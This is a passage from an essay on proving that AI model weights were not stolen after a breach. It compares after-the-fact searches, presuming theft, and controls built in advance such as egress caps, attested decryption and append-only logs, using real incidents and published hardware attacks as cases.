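The attackers' motive might have added to that false comfort. Fireworks attributes the credential breach to a criminal group that makes money from LLMjacking, hijacking companies' access to language models and reselling it. Such a group wants access keys and has little obvious use for a customer's unfinished model, but if Bloomberg's account is right, the intruder reached some unfinished customer models.

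Fireworks also knew by 9 October that the intruder had obtained customers' keys, which could open data held elsewhere. Searching Fireworks' own systems for signs of access to data was therefore not enough. Someone also had to find out what each key opened, and often only the customer could say.

### What Fireworks' customers found

Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced a theft of their data to a provider. Uber did not name the provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks. David cautions that none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all three thefts.

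Uber's case illustrates how little a provider's search of its own systems can cover. According to David, an attacker used the provider's valid credentials on 7 October to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the provider. Uber's alerts never went off. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Uber heard from the provider on 9 October and found on 13 October that the attacker had accessed its data. If the provider had stayed silent, Uber could have truthfully reported no evidence of a theft.

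Uber has also reported that it has not identified any misuse of the data. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports that the breach affected more than 149,000 people. If a criminal used one of their licences to open an account with another business, Uber would have no obvious way of knowing. A search for misuse would probably find little whether or not any had occurred, so finding none is weak evidence that the data was not misused.

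Notion, which makes workplace software, found no customer data in its first check after a breach, but learned within days that intruders had accessed some. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told the company on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of Notion's data. Notion examined the set and found synthetic test data but no customer data. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data. The final set of accessed data, which Fireworks confirmed on 8 November, contained transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI.

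Notion seems to have examined the original set correctly. But its customers wanted to know whether intruders had taken any of their data, and the answer depended on whether Fireworks had found everything. Notion had some reason to expect little to be found because, according to Cornelißen, Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain Notion's data, but Notion learned during the investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Deleting the data on 4 November was a sensible way to prevent further theft, although it probably made it harder for Notion to check for itself what Fireworks had been holding.

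Other companies have relied on a supplier's word in much the same way. Knox Systems' *statement regarding the reported rapidfort security incident* concludes that there is "no evidence" that a breach at RapidFort affected Knox or its customers. Knox based this partly on its own review and partly on what RapidFort told it. Notion's wording is more careful than Microsoft's was in 2023. Notion tells customers it has not contacted that it has not identified their workspace as affected and that it is still investigating.

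Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had to follow the intruder through several systems. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of coding sessions. A few of those records contained other credentials, which gave access to some of the workplace tools Cursor's staff used. The attacker stole another credential from data in Cursor's internal systems and used it on 29 October to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.

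Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, identified one malicious version of the extension, 2.1.313, and reported no evidence that the attacker had affected other versions. Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* listed two malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. A user who had installed only 2.1.312 and trusted the original notice would have had no reason to check their computer.

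The October notice also included a short command that users could run to check their own machines. The command looks for the login key that the malicious extension adds and, if it finds none, prints "No key found; machine not impacted". It can establish only the first part of that message, because the key would also be missing if the extension had failed to add it or if someone had since removed it. The extension also sent details of the machine to the attacker, and deleting the key would not undo that.

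Cursor supports some of its other negative findings much better. It says that it ships its official app from a separate system that the attacker never accessed, and that it checked every other extension in the marketplace for authenticity. But it gives no reason for its statement that the attacker did not affect customers' code repositories. Cursor was more cautious in its actions than in its wording. It replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, including those it had no evidence the attacker had seen, and temporarily disabled services "well beyond what the evidence required".

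### Diligent searches and narrow questions

Nobody can tell from these cases how often the search standard fails, because companies don't issue corrections to findings that were right and can't correct errors that nobody has discovered. The cases do show that competent investigators can miss evidence by searching records that don't contain it. Okta's staff spent two weeks looking for suspicious downloads, and two more weeks on the logs linked to support cases would not have revealed a download made through the Files tab. Notion could have re-examined the test data repeatedly without learning that Fireworks had more to report.

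At both companies, the correction depended on information from outside the original search. BeyondTrust supplied a network address, the log contained a file size that did not fit, and Fireworks sent a further warning. Investigators can look for such information deliberately, for example by checking whether their reconstruction of the theft accounts for all the data that left.

Defenders of the search standard can reasonably reply that asking the right question is part of being diligent, but this makes the standard much more demanding. A company would have to list the routes a thief could have used and show that its search covered each one. Citing the weeks the search took or the outside firm it hired would no longer be enough. A lab could examine a complete log of reads from its main storage area, correctly find nothing suspicious, and still have lost its weights through a copy elsewhere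 that nobody had listed.

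## The view that whatever could be reached should be treated as taken

Under the search standard, a lab benefits from overlooking a copy of its weights, because it has one fewer place to search and is less likely to find evidence of theft. A lab that never switched on its logs benefits even more. The presumption of access removes this advantage, because anything within the attackers' reach that the lab cannot account for counts as taken.

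### Why missing records should count against whoever failed to keep them

Long before a breach, an organisation decides which logs to pay for and when to delete them. The people whose data it holds have no say in these decisions, and most never hear about them. Under the presumption, an organisation with poor logs has to report a larger loss than one with good logs, so it has a reason to keep better logs before an attack.

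Defenders of the presumption also point to the cost of mistakes. An organisation that treats safe data as taken has raised a false alarm, and one that treats stolen data as safe has given a false reassurance. Let *p* be the probability of theft given everything the investigators know, *A* the cost of a false alarm, and *R* the harm from a false reassurance that a prompt response would have prevented. Treating the data as taken is then cheaper on average whenever

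*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If *R* is 99 times *A*, the organisation should respond to any theft that is more than 1% likely. Passwords often meet this condition, because replacing one takes minutes and a thief can use it to get into everything it opens.

The presumption is therefore a rule about how to act and what to tell people. An organisation can follow it while thinking theft is quite unlikely.

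### The burden of proof in US health-privacy law

US law has applied an explicit presumption of this kind to patient records since 2013. eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors. If someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses patient information in a way the privacy rules forbid, the law presumes a breach. The organisation can avoid notifying patients by demonstrating a "low probability" that the information "has been compromised". It carries the burden of proof, and its risk assessment must cover at least four factors. Although the rule does not concern AI, it is a useful model of who has to prove what.

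The US health department explained each factor in a January 2013 commentary, which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces (HIPAA is the law behind the rule). The last column below adds a comparable question a lab might ask about its weights.

| Factor | The department's explanation | Comparable question about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and extent of the information | Names and addresses identify patients directly; discharge dates and diagnoses may not | Were the files complete and readable? |
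| Who used or received it | A recipient with its own legal duty to protect patient data is less worrying | Could the intruder run the model or sell it? |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Forensic analysis of a recovered laptop may show that nobody accessed the files | Do the records cover every route by which the weights could have left? |
| How far the organisation has reduced the risk | A trusted recipient may give assurances that it has destroyed the information | Did anyone recover the files before the intruder could copy them again? |

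Only the third factor concerns whether anyone took the data. The department gives the example of a clinic that faxes a record to the wrong doctor, who calls to say that he has destroyed it. The clinic may be able to show a low probability of compromise, even though the doctor received the record. A lab that wanted to say nobody took its weights could not rely on the intruder's identity or good intentions, which would affect only how worried it should be if the weights had been taken.

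The laptop example is closer to a lab's problem, because the thief could have read the files and the owner has to show that he didn't. It also rather favours the owner, since a careful thief could remove the disk and copy it without altering it, and forensic analysis might then find nothing. The rule sets no percentage for "low probability", so the organisation and the regulator have to argue over how much such possibilities matter.

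The department's interim rule was weaker, requiring notification only if the breach posed a significant risk of harm to the patient. About 60 public comments supported that test, including some from hospitals and health plans, and about 10 opposed it, mostly from members of Congress and consumer groups. The department dropped the test because it was too subjective and some people thought it set a higher bar for notification than the department intended. But the department also refused to require a notice after every improper disclosure, since routine notices might cause patients "unnecessary anxiety or even eventual apathy". Defenders of the search standard raise the same concern about false alarms, which the department addressed by letting organisations rebut the presumption.

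The presumption also applies to ransomware. *New HHS guidance on ransomware and HIPAA* (2016) quotes the department's position that criminals who encrypt patient records have acquired them, because they have taken control of them. A hospital must therefore presume a breach even if it has no sign that anyone copied a file. The manufacturer in the European Data Protection Board's example could probably rebut such a presumption because its logs showed no outgoing data, but a hospital without such logs would find it much harder.

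The rule also limits how long an organisation can wait for its investigators. It must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach, counted from when it would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence. Security Boulevard's *Health Entities and Ransomware* (2026) describes a settlement with Assured Imaging over a ransomware attack in May 2020. Regulators alleged that the attackers had exfiltrated data on 244,813 people, that the company had never carried out a proper risk analysis and that it had missed the 60-day deadline. The company paid $375,000, or about $1.50 per person. If that is typical, the penalty may be too small to persuade many companies to spend more on logs.

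### The US personnel files and the British electoral registers

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, holds files on security clearance applicants. According to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee dated the attackers' first access to July 2012. The agency began logging traffic in and out of its background-check system only in March 2014, after learning that the attackers had taken documents describing its data systems. A committee staffer put the unrecorded period at about 17 months, although the two dates are about 20 months apart. The committee's staff concluded that the country "will never know with complete certainty" which documents the attackers took.

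Investigators could establish much more about the later thefts:

- background-check records in July and August 2014, 21.5 million in all;
- 4.2 million personnel records in December 2014;
- 5.6 million sets of fingerprints in March 2015.

The agency's new monitoring still missed malware that the attackers installed in May 2014 and later used to steal the background-check records. For the period before March 2014, the government could name some of what the attackers took, such as system manuals, but could not rule out that they had taken anything else they could reach.

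House Democrats declined to support the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). The objections Nextgov describes are about how the report assigned blame, especially its treatment of contractors, and they don't dispute the logging gap. The report also found that the agency misled the public about the extent of the damage. An agency with poor records should have been especially careful about such claims, since it had little evidence for any upper limit on what it had lost.

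An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued that the government could mitigate its losses from the OPM breach because it knew what China had taken, and that an undetected theft would have been far worse. This is less reassuring given the logging gap, since the government knew only part of what it had lost, but the reasoning supports treating whatever could be reached as taken. An intelligence agency that assumes a file is in foreign hands can reassign the officer it describes, instead of leaving the officer exposed while it waits for proof that the records can't supply.

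Britain's Electoral Commission faced similar uncertainty about its copies of the electoral registers. In *The Electoral Commission reprimand*, the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, dates the first break-in to 24 August 2021. That October an employee reported that the commission's mail server was sending spam. The commission found and removed malware, and the National Cyber Security Centre strongly recommended a wider investigation. The commission thought the incident was isolated and did little more, partly because it was about to replace the old servers. It did not identify the larger intrusion until October 2022. Investigators could not determine whether one of the intruders had kept access over the winter or had broken in again in March 2022.

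Computer Weekly's *UK voter data hacked in cyber attack on election watchdog* quotes the Electoral Commission's chief executive, Shaun McNally, as saying that it knew which systems the attackers could reach but was "not able to know conclusively" which files they had accessed. The ICO criticised the commission's software updates and passwords but did not attribute this uncertainty to missing logs, so it may have had another cause. The commission still notified the public in August 2023, giving as its reason the volume of data "potentially viewed or removed" (Sims, *The Electoral Commission flags major cyber attack by “hostile actors”*). The registers covered about 40 million people, and the commission advised everyone registered between 2014 and 2022 to stay vigilant.

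The presumption seems to have been right. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Blames China for 2021 Hack Targeting Millions of Voters' Data*, the National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2024 that a China-backed group had very probably exfiltrated both emails and register data. If the commission had announced that it had found no evidence of theft, it would have falsely reassured millions of people. Still, the notice was of limited practical use to them, because few people can change their name or address and the commission thought the register data did not pose a high risk.

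### Two companies that chose the presumption

CircleCI runs a service that builds and tests software for other companies, so it stores passwords and access keys for many of their systems. In December 2022 an intruder used malware on an engineer's laptop to steal a login session and copied customers' keys from CircleCI's databases. The databases were encrypted, but the intruder had also extracted encryption keys from a running program.

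On 31 December, CircleCI began replacing all its customers' access tokens for GitHub, a site where developers store code. It knew of one compromised token at the time and was unsure whether the problem went further. On 4 January 2023 it told every customer to replace "any and all secrets" stored on its platform, in an email that The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach* reproduces. CircleCI had more than a million users, according to SiliconANGLE's *DevOps platform CircleCI warns users about security breach* (2023). By the time CircleCI published its full account, fewer than five customers had reported that someone had used their keys to enter other systems. CircleCI acknowledged that it could not see such misuse itself, so the true number could be higher.

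A theft certainly took place here, but CircleCI had to presume its extent. It told customers to assume that the intruder had accessed every secret they had stored. It also had to presume a start date. In its January email, CircleCI asked customers to check their logs from 21 December. In its full account, it moved the date back to 16 December, when the intruder compromised the laptop, even though it had no evidence of activity affecting customers before 19 December.

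Much of the burden fell on customers. Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records 673 hours, or four weeks, between CircleCI's alert and the completion of repairs on the British ministry's cloud platform. The work itself may have taken far less time, but the case weakens the argument that the presumption punishes whoever kept poor records, because the party that has to act on it is often someone else. If a provider lacks the logs to show what happened to a lab's weights, the lab has to treat them as taken and bears most of the burden.

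Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, applied the presumption mostly to itself. In November 2023, an intruder got into its internal wiki, bug database and source code using four credentials stolen in the Okta breach the month before. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of others but not these four, because it mistakenly believed they were unused. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas describe what the company did next.

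| What Cloudflare did | Extent | Evidence that the intruder had reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced credentials for live systems | More than 5,000 | The intruder had used four |
| Examined systems forensically | 4,893 | Signs of access only to the wiki, bug database and code systems and their server |
| Reinstalled and restarted machines | Every machine in the global network | None |
| Treated code repositories as stolen | 76 | The intruder had gathered them on a server; nobody could confirm that they left it |
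| Replaced equipment in a new data centre in Brazil | The centre's equipment | Failed attempts to get in; the manufacturers found nothing |

The main effort lasted from 27 November to 5 January and involved much of Cloudflare's technical staff. Prince and colleagues explain that the company wanted to shut the intruder out even if its staff had missed something in the logs. The security company CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, so much of this work was probably unnecessary. Cloudflare could not have known that in November, when it had just seen that neglecting four credentials could lead to a breach.

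Cloudflare also relied on its search more than this list suggests. It had 11,904 code repositories, of which the intruder viewed 120 and gathered 76 for download. Strictly treating whatever could be reached as taken would have covered every repository the stolen account could open, but Cloudflare used its records to narrow these to 76. It combined the two approaches again in a later breach involving customer support data. It told customers to consider anything they had shared in support tickets compromised, then searched the data itself and found 104 of its own access tokens.

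### Passwords can be replaced and weights cannot

CircleCI and Cloudflare, or their customers, could replace almost everything the companies presumed stolen. Prince and colleagues say that even with its source code, Cloudflare cared less about the loss itself than about the keys and security flaws the code might contain, and it could replace the keys and fix the flaws. With model weights, the file itself is what's valuable, and the lab cannot recall a stolen copy.

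Critics can therefore argue that the presumption makes little sense for weights. In the formula above, *R* includes only harm that a response would prevent. If the lab can prevent very little, *R* is small however terrible the theft, and the lab should wait for stronger evidence. When *R* equals *A*, for example, it should act only if theft is more likely than not.

How much harm a response could prevent depends on what the lab would do. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary lab whose intruder spent nine days in its cloud account, cannot account for every route to its weights and puts the chance of theft at 5%. Then a measure is worth taking if the harm it would prevent after a real theft is more than 19 times the loss it would cause if there had been no theft.

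Larkfield's easiest useful measure is probably to notify its government in confidence, describing what the intruder could reach and what it cannot determine from its logs. Intelligence agencies may be able to find that out from the thief's side. The National Cyber Security Centre eventually reached a firmer conclusion about the electoral registers than the commission had, although it has not said publicly how. The government could also warn hospitals, power companies and others who might face attacks that use the model.

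Larkfield would next have to assume that an adversary is running the model without safeguards. The thief could also train the model further so that it no longer refused dangerous requests. Larkfield could do the same training in a secure setting to find out the worst the model could do. If the model were good at finding flaws in widely used software, Larkfield could find those flaws first and report them to the software's makers. This would take weeks of skilled work and a lot of computing power, but it would have some value even if nobody had stolen anything.

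Larkfield's release plans are harder to decide. A thief with the weights can look privately for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards and then try them on Larkfield's public service, so Larkfield would need to test those safeguards again. It might also postpone a more capable model that shares much of the stolen one's design. But delaying the release of the stolen model would not stop the thief, and could hold back people who would have used it for defence. Larkfield also should not publish the weights on the theory that they have already been stolen, because one possible thief having a copy is much less dangerous than everyone having one.

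The revised security plan would resemble Cloudflare's, with new credentials, rebuilt machines and another review of the route the intruder used. Larkfield should also keep protecting the weights it has presumed stolen, because they may not have been taken, and even if they were, a second thief could be worse than the first.

Taking some of these measures over a false alarm would be very expensive. A large lab that postponed a major release could lose a lot of revenue and some customers. The government's reaction could do even more harm. If officials believed a rival state had the model, they might retaliate against that state, or press labs to skip safety testing to stay ahead.

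### The defenders' reply

Defenders of this view can answer that the government faced the same problem with the OPM files. Nobody can give 5.6 million people new fingerprints, but knowing about the theft was still useful because agencies could change how they used the prints and where they sent the people whose prints were stolen. Stolen weights can't be recalled, which is also a reason to act early. Larkfield does more good by reporting flaws before the thief has learned to use the model than by reporting them a year later.

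They can also point out that Larkfield need not take every measure at once. At a 5% chance of theft, a confidential warning and a search for software flaws could easily pass the 19-to-1 test, while delaying a release by six months might fail it. Larkfield could postpone the release only if new evidence raised the probability. This seems to me the right way to apply the presumption to weights, though it is less simple than CircleCI's instruction to replace everything.

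The defenders' best point is that the presumption only bars Larkfield from publicly claiming, without evidence, that the weights are safe. Larkfield does not have to announce a theft. It can say "we cannot rule out that the intruder copied our weights", which does much less harm than a false report of a theft.

That sentence is useful only if some labs don't have to publish it. Cloudflare could treat only 76 repositories as taken because it had detailed records of what the intruder did, while OPM had no such records for the months before March 2014. A lab in OPM's position would have to presume its weights stolen after every serious intrusion, and governments would soon learn to ignore the warning.

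## The view that only controls built beforehand can support the conclusion

A lab can avoid issuing that warning after every intrusion only if it prepares beforehand. Under the strictest version of this idea, the design standard, a lab can say that nobody took its weights only if it had already built its systems so that a theft either was impossible in the time available or would have left a record the thief could not erase.

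### The case for building the evidence first

An event can't be logged after it has happened, so once Microsoft knew that Storm-0558 had its signing key, it could not produce the missing logs. Its search for forged tokens went much better, largely because of a mismatch between key and token that Microsoft had not planned. Defenders of the design standard don't want the answer to depend on such luck.

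They also argue that building controls beforehand addresses the problem of motive. After a breach, a company chooses which logs are relevant and when to stop looking, and it usually hopes for a particular answer. A company that builds a control in advance decides what will count as evidence before it knows which answer it will want. Outsiders can also test the control before a breach, and the company can fix any flaws they find.

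Model weights suit this approach unusually well because they are very large and a lab can restrict the number of places that hold them. The servers that run the model also do much the same thing all day, which makes it easier to set a tight limit and notice when something exceeds it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes their behaviour as "predictable and narrowly focused".

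Research ideas are much harder to protect this way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a thief can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A lab might therefore have good evidence that its weights were not taken, but almost no evidence about whether its training methods were.

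### From RAND's study to the current drafts

RAND's 2024 study of weight security set out much of this thinking early. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says that it identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and defines five security levels. It considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. SecurityWeek describes the study's advice as focusing heavily on limiting and controlling access to the weights, with further hardening to stop them leaving. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) cites the study as one source of the proposal to restrict how much data can leave a data centre.

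RAND was concerned with preventing theft, which is slightly different from proving afterwards that no theft took place. The same controls help with both, because a lab that can show a route was closed doesn't need a log of the traffic on it.

Anthropic put one of these ideas into practice in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls and identifies limits on outgoing bandwidth as the most experimental. In its announcement, Anthropic explained that because weights are so large, slowing outgoing traffic gives the defender an advantage. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights without being noticed first. It called the existing limits preliminary and gave no figure for them.

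These protections had a narrower purpose than the design standard requires. Anthropic aimed them at criminals, corporate spies and similar groups. It excluded government hackers who target Anthropic specifically, and insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. A group like Storm-0558 would probably have been out of scope. Anthropic considered attacks on cloud providers and required partners that host its models to have equivalent controls. Its examples of such controls include audit logs, penetration tests and access approval, but not egress limits. After a breach at a provider, the provider's own egress limits matter most.

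The most ambitious design so far is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier labs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a lab would need to meet RAND's highest security level, against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It calls for hardware that physically restricts the data leaving the machines that hold the weights, so that a theft would fail "even if attempts go undetected". This comes closest to the design standard, because a finding based on that hardware would not depend on anyone noticing the intruder.

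Labs cannot yet rely on it. The draft is version 0.1 and does not yet settle the bandwidth limits, and its goal is to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. It is also designed for a network with no outside connections, used for training and internal work. A lab that serves its models to the public over the internet could not adopt it unchanged. SecurityWeek reports that RAND, in its 2024 study, had already doubted whether current methods could secure complex future models that have to interact with the internet.

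### Egress limits

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a network in a given time. A lab draws a boundary around the machines that hold the weights and measures how much legitimate output crosses it. It then sets the cap a little above that amount, ideally in hardware that an intruder with administrator rights cannot reconfigure, and tests it by trying to send out a dummy file as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues include regular tests for exfiltration but leave each organisation to decide how often to run them.

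A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

An investigator can also run this calculation the other way, multiplying the cap by the length of the intrusion to find the most that anyone could have sent out. The table shows this maximum for the nine days that an intruder spent in the cloud account of Larkfield, the imaginary lab, and for 122 days, the median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases.

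| Cap | Time to send 1 terabyte | Most that could leave in 9 days | Most that could leave in 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 97 terabytes | 1,318 terabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 972 gigabytes | 13 terabytes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 97 gigabytes | 1.3 terabytes |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 10 gigabytes | 132 gigabytes |

A cap of 10 megabits per second would have let Larkfield's intruder take 97% of the file. At 1 megabit per second, the intruder could have taken no more than about a tenth, far short of a working model. Even that cap would not have been enough against a spy who stayed for 122 days. A lab therefore has to set its cap according to how long an intruder might go unnoticed, which it can only estimate.

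The cap also has to allow for compression, which makes the weights easier to steal, as the title of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* indicates. If a thief could shrink the terabyte to a quarter of its size and still have a useful model, sending it out at 10 megabits per second would take 2.3 days instead of 9.3. The lab should therefore base its cap on the smallest version that would still be useful to a thief.

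If the cap held throughout the intrusion and was low enough, nobody sent the full weights across that boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. That includes methods nobody has thought of, which Microsoft's list of 46 hypotheses could not cover. The finding would also hold if the traffic logs were lost, provided the lab could still show that the cap had been on.

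The finding covers only data that crosses the boundary where the lab measures. If an intruder copied the weights into another customer's account at the same provider, the data might never leave the data centre. A download straight from the provider's storage service would also bypass a cap on the lab's rented network. The lab can reduce this problem by drawing the boundary tightly around the machines and storage that hold the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also suggests limiting transfers between internal components.

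Backups often sit outside such a boundary, and a bandwidth cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds another physical route by having a lab send data on encrypted physical media when it needs to move more than the cap allows. The lab would then have to account for each of those disks.

A popular service may also produce too much ordinary traffic to cap usefully. Ten megabits per second can carry roughly 200,000 English words every second, which would meet much of a text service's needs, but images and video need far more. A lab that had to allow 1 gigabit per second could rule out the theft of a 1-terabyte model only if the intruder had access for less than about two hours.

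Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* acknowledges that strict caps can harm legitimate users, but notes that text compresses much better than weights, so a lab could compress its answers and lower the cap. It also suggests that the most capable models could give very short answers to questions from a less capable model, which would write the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. These measures would change a lab's product to get better evidence, and a lab might reasonably adopt them only for its most dangerous models.

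### Encrypted weights and keys held elsewhere

Encryption can protect the backups and disks that an egress limit doesn't cover, as it protected the manufacturer's data in the European Data Protection Board's ransomware example. A lab can encrypt its stored weights too, but it has to decrypt them to run the model, usually on the provider's machines.

Trusted hardware is meant to make this safe. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the provider runs the chip, while the manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor encrypts a rented machine's memory with keys that the provider's software never has. Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) extend this protection to the weights in their own memory and to the links between chips.

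The hardware also supplies attestation, which is cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. A lab could use it as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights on its own premises and uploads only the encrypted files.
2. It keeps the decryption key on a server outside the provider.
3. A rented machine starts up in protected mode, and its processor and GPUs produce signed reports on their state and on the software they have loaded.
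4. The lab's key server checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the software with a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected machine can read, and records that it did so.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

If the key server's record shows that it released keys only to approved machines, a thief with a backup, a disk snapshot or a stolen drive would have only unreadable files. Investigators could then examine a short list of key releases, held on the lab's own server, instead of a very long list of who had read the files at the provider.

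This evidence fails if the lab left an unencrypted copy of the weights somewhere, perhaps from training or a research project. It also fails if the intruder took over the key server or added malicious software to the approved list. To get access to weights at Anthropic, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. If a lab applied the same rule to changes to the approved list, an intruder could not alter the list with one stolen account.

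Approved software can have flaws too, and attestation describes what a machine loaded at launch, not everything it did afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might extract data by combining operations that are each permitted, and that current hardware has no mechanism to stop this. They also note that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs still depend on the main processor for some of their protection, so a weakness in that processor can expose the weights on the GPU.

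### The 2025 attacks on trusted hardware

In the autumn of 2025, two teams of researchers exploited weaknesses of this kind, each by inserting a small circuit board between a server's memory and its motherboard. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both attacks to a shortcut in the hardware that produces the same encrypted result when a server writes the same data to the same place in memory.

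The first attack, Battering RAM, manipulates signals to reach memory that should be off limits. It uses a board that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work. The university's researchers warn that someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

The second, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), observes encrypted data on its way to and from newer memory and works out secrets from the repetitions. The team built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU workloads without protection while appearing protected.

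For a lab, the false reports are the greater worry after a remote break-in. A hacker would need an accomplice inside the data centre to attack the machine running the weights, but he could forge an attestation using a key taken from his own server, anywhere in the world. He could then use the forged attestation to request the decryption key from the lab's key server. If the key server checked only the signatures and the software version, it would release the decryption key and record the release as normal, and investigators would later find nothing wrong with the record.

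The manufacturers do not plan to fix this in current products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and its response to the KU Leuven team, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), give the same reason for planning no mitigations. The companies can fairly say that they never promised to protect against someone with access to the motherboard. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also urged customers to guard their machines and pointed to an extra form of memory encryption on some of its processors.

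A software update would not be enough, because Intel has indicated, according to Chuang and colleagues, that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with one. Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack, but the victims of such an attack might have no record of it.

Labs can do more about forged reports than the manufacturers can. Every server processor of this kind has a unique identifier, and Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to specific processors in places known to be secure. Sakurai has built a tool for this, in which the organisation that manages the machines signs a certificate for each processor and the key server checks that the identifier in the attestation matches one of them. In tests on Intel hardware this added about five milliseconds.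 A key taken from a hacker's own server would fail the check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's processor.

The certificates prove who manages a machine, but someone still has to guard it. Sakurai's design explicitly assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. A lab that encrypted its weights to avoid trusting its provider would therefore still have to trust the provider's guards and technicians. That is a real weakness, but the lab would need to trust the provider much less than if it relied on all the provider's software and every administrator.

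Some attacks need no physical access and could also defeat the list of approved processors. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged attestations from an older generation of AMD server chips using software alone. Tom's Hardware describes another flaw, Fabricked, that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports. An intruder with full control of the provider's servers might be able to use such a flaw on a processor the lab had approved. The lab can refuse to send keys to a vulnerable generation of chips, but only once it knows about the flaw. Investigators who rely on attestation therefore need to check for flaws disclosed after the breach as well as those known at the time.

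### Append-only logs and planted test events

The record of key releases is useful only if an intruder could not have edited it. Thiergart and colleagues call for labs to check attestation continuously and to keep tamper-evident logs. One way to do this is to make the log append-only, so that systems can add entries but nobody can change or remove one without detection.

The usual technique relies on fingerprints, also called hashes. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data produces a completely different number. Whenever a system adds an entry to the log, it calculates a new fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so the latest fingerprint depends on every entry so far.

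The lab sends the latest fingerprint at short intervals, for example every minute, to an outside auditor or someone else whose systems an intruder is unlikely to control as well. After a breach, investigators recalculate the fingerprints from the log and compare them with the auditor's copies. If an intruder had deleted an entry from Tuesday afternoon, every later fingerprint would not match.

A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so a year's worth at one per minute takes up only about 17 megabytes. The auditor never sees the log, which makes the arrangement easier for a secretive lab to accept. But nobody can rebuild a deleted log from its fingerprints, so the lab also needs to keep a copy of the log out of the intruder's reach.

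Matching fingerprints prove that no one changed a log entry after the auditor received the fingerprint covering it, but not that the log was complete. If an intruder turned off the recording of file reads before copying the weights, or the lab had never turned it on, the fingerprints would still match and the log would show no trace of the copying.

Planted test events address this weakness. At random times, the lab's staff read a harmless file through each route that a thief might use, or send a known amount of data out of the network, and then check that the expected log entries appear. CISA did something similar when it imitated Storm-0558's method of extracting mail, but only after the theft. Tests already running would provide evidence from the days of the intrusion. Investigators would also learn which entries to look for. A single test could have shown Okta's staff that the Files tab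 had its own type of log entry.

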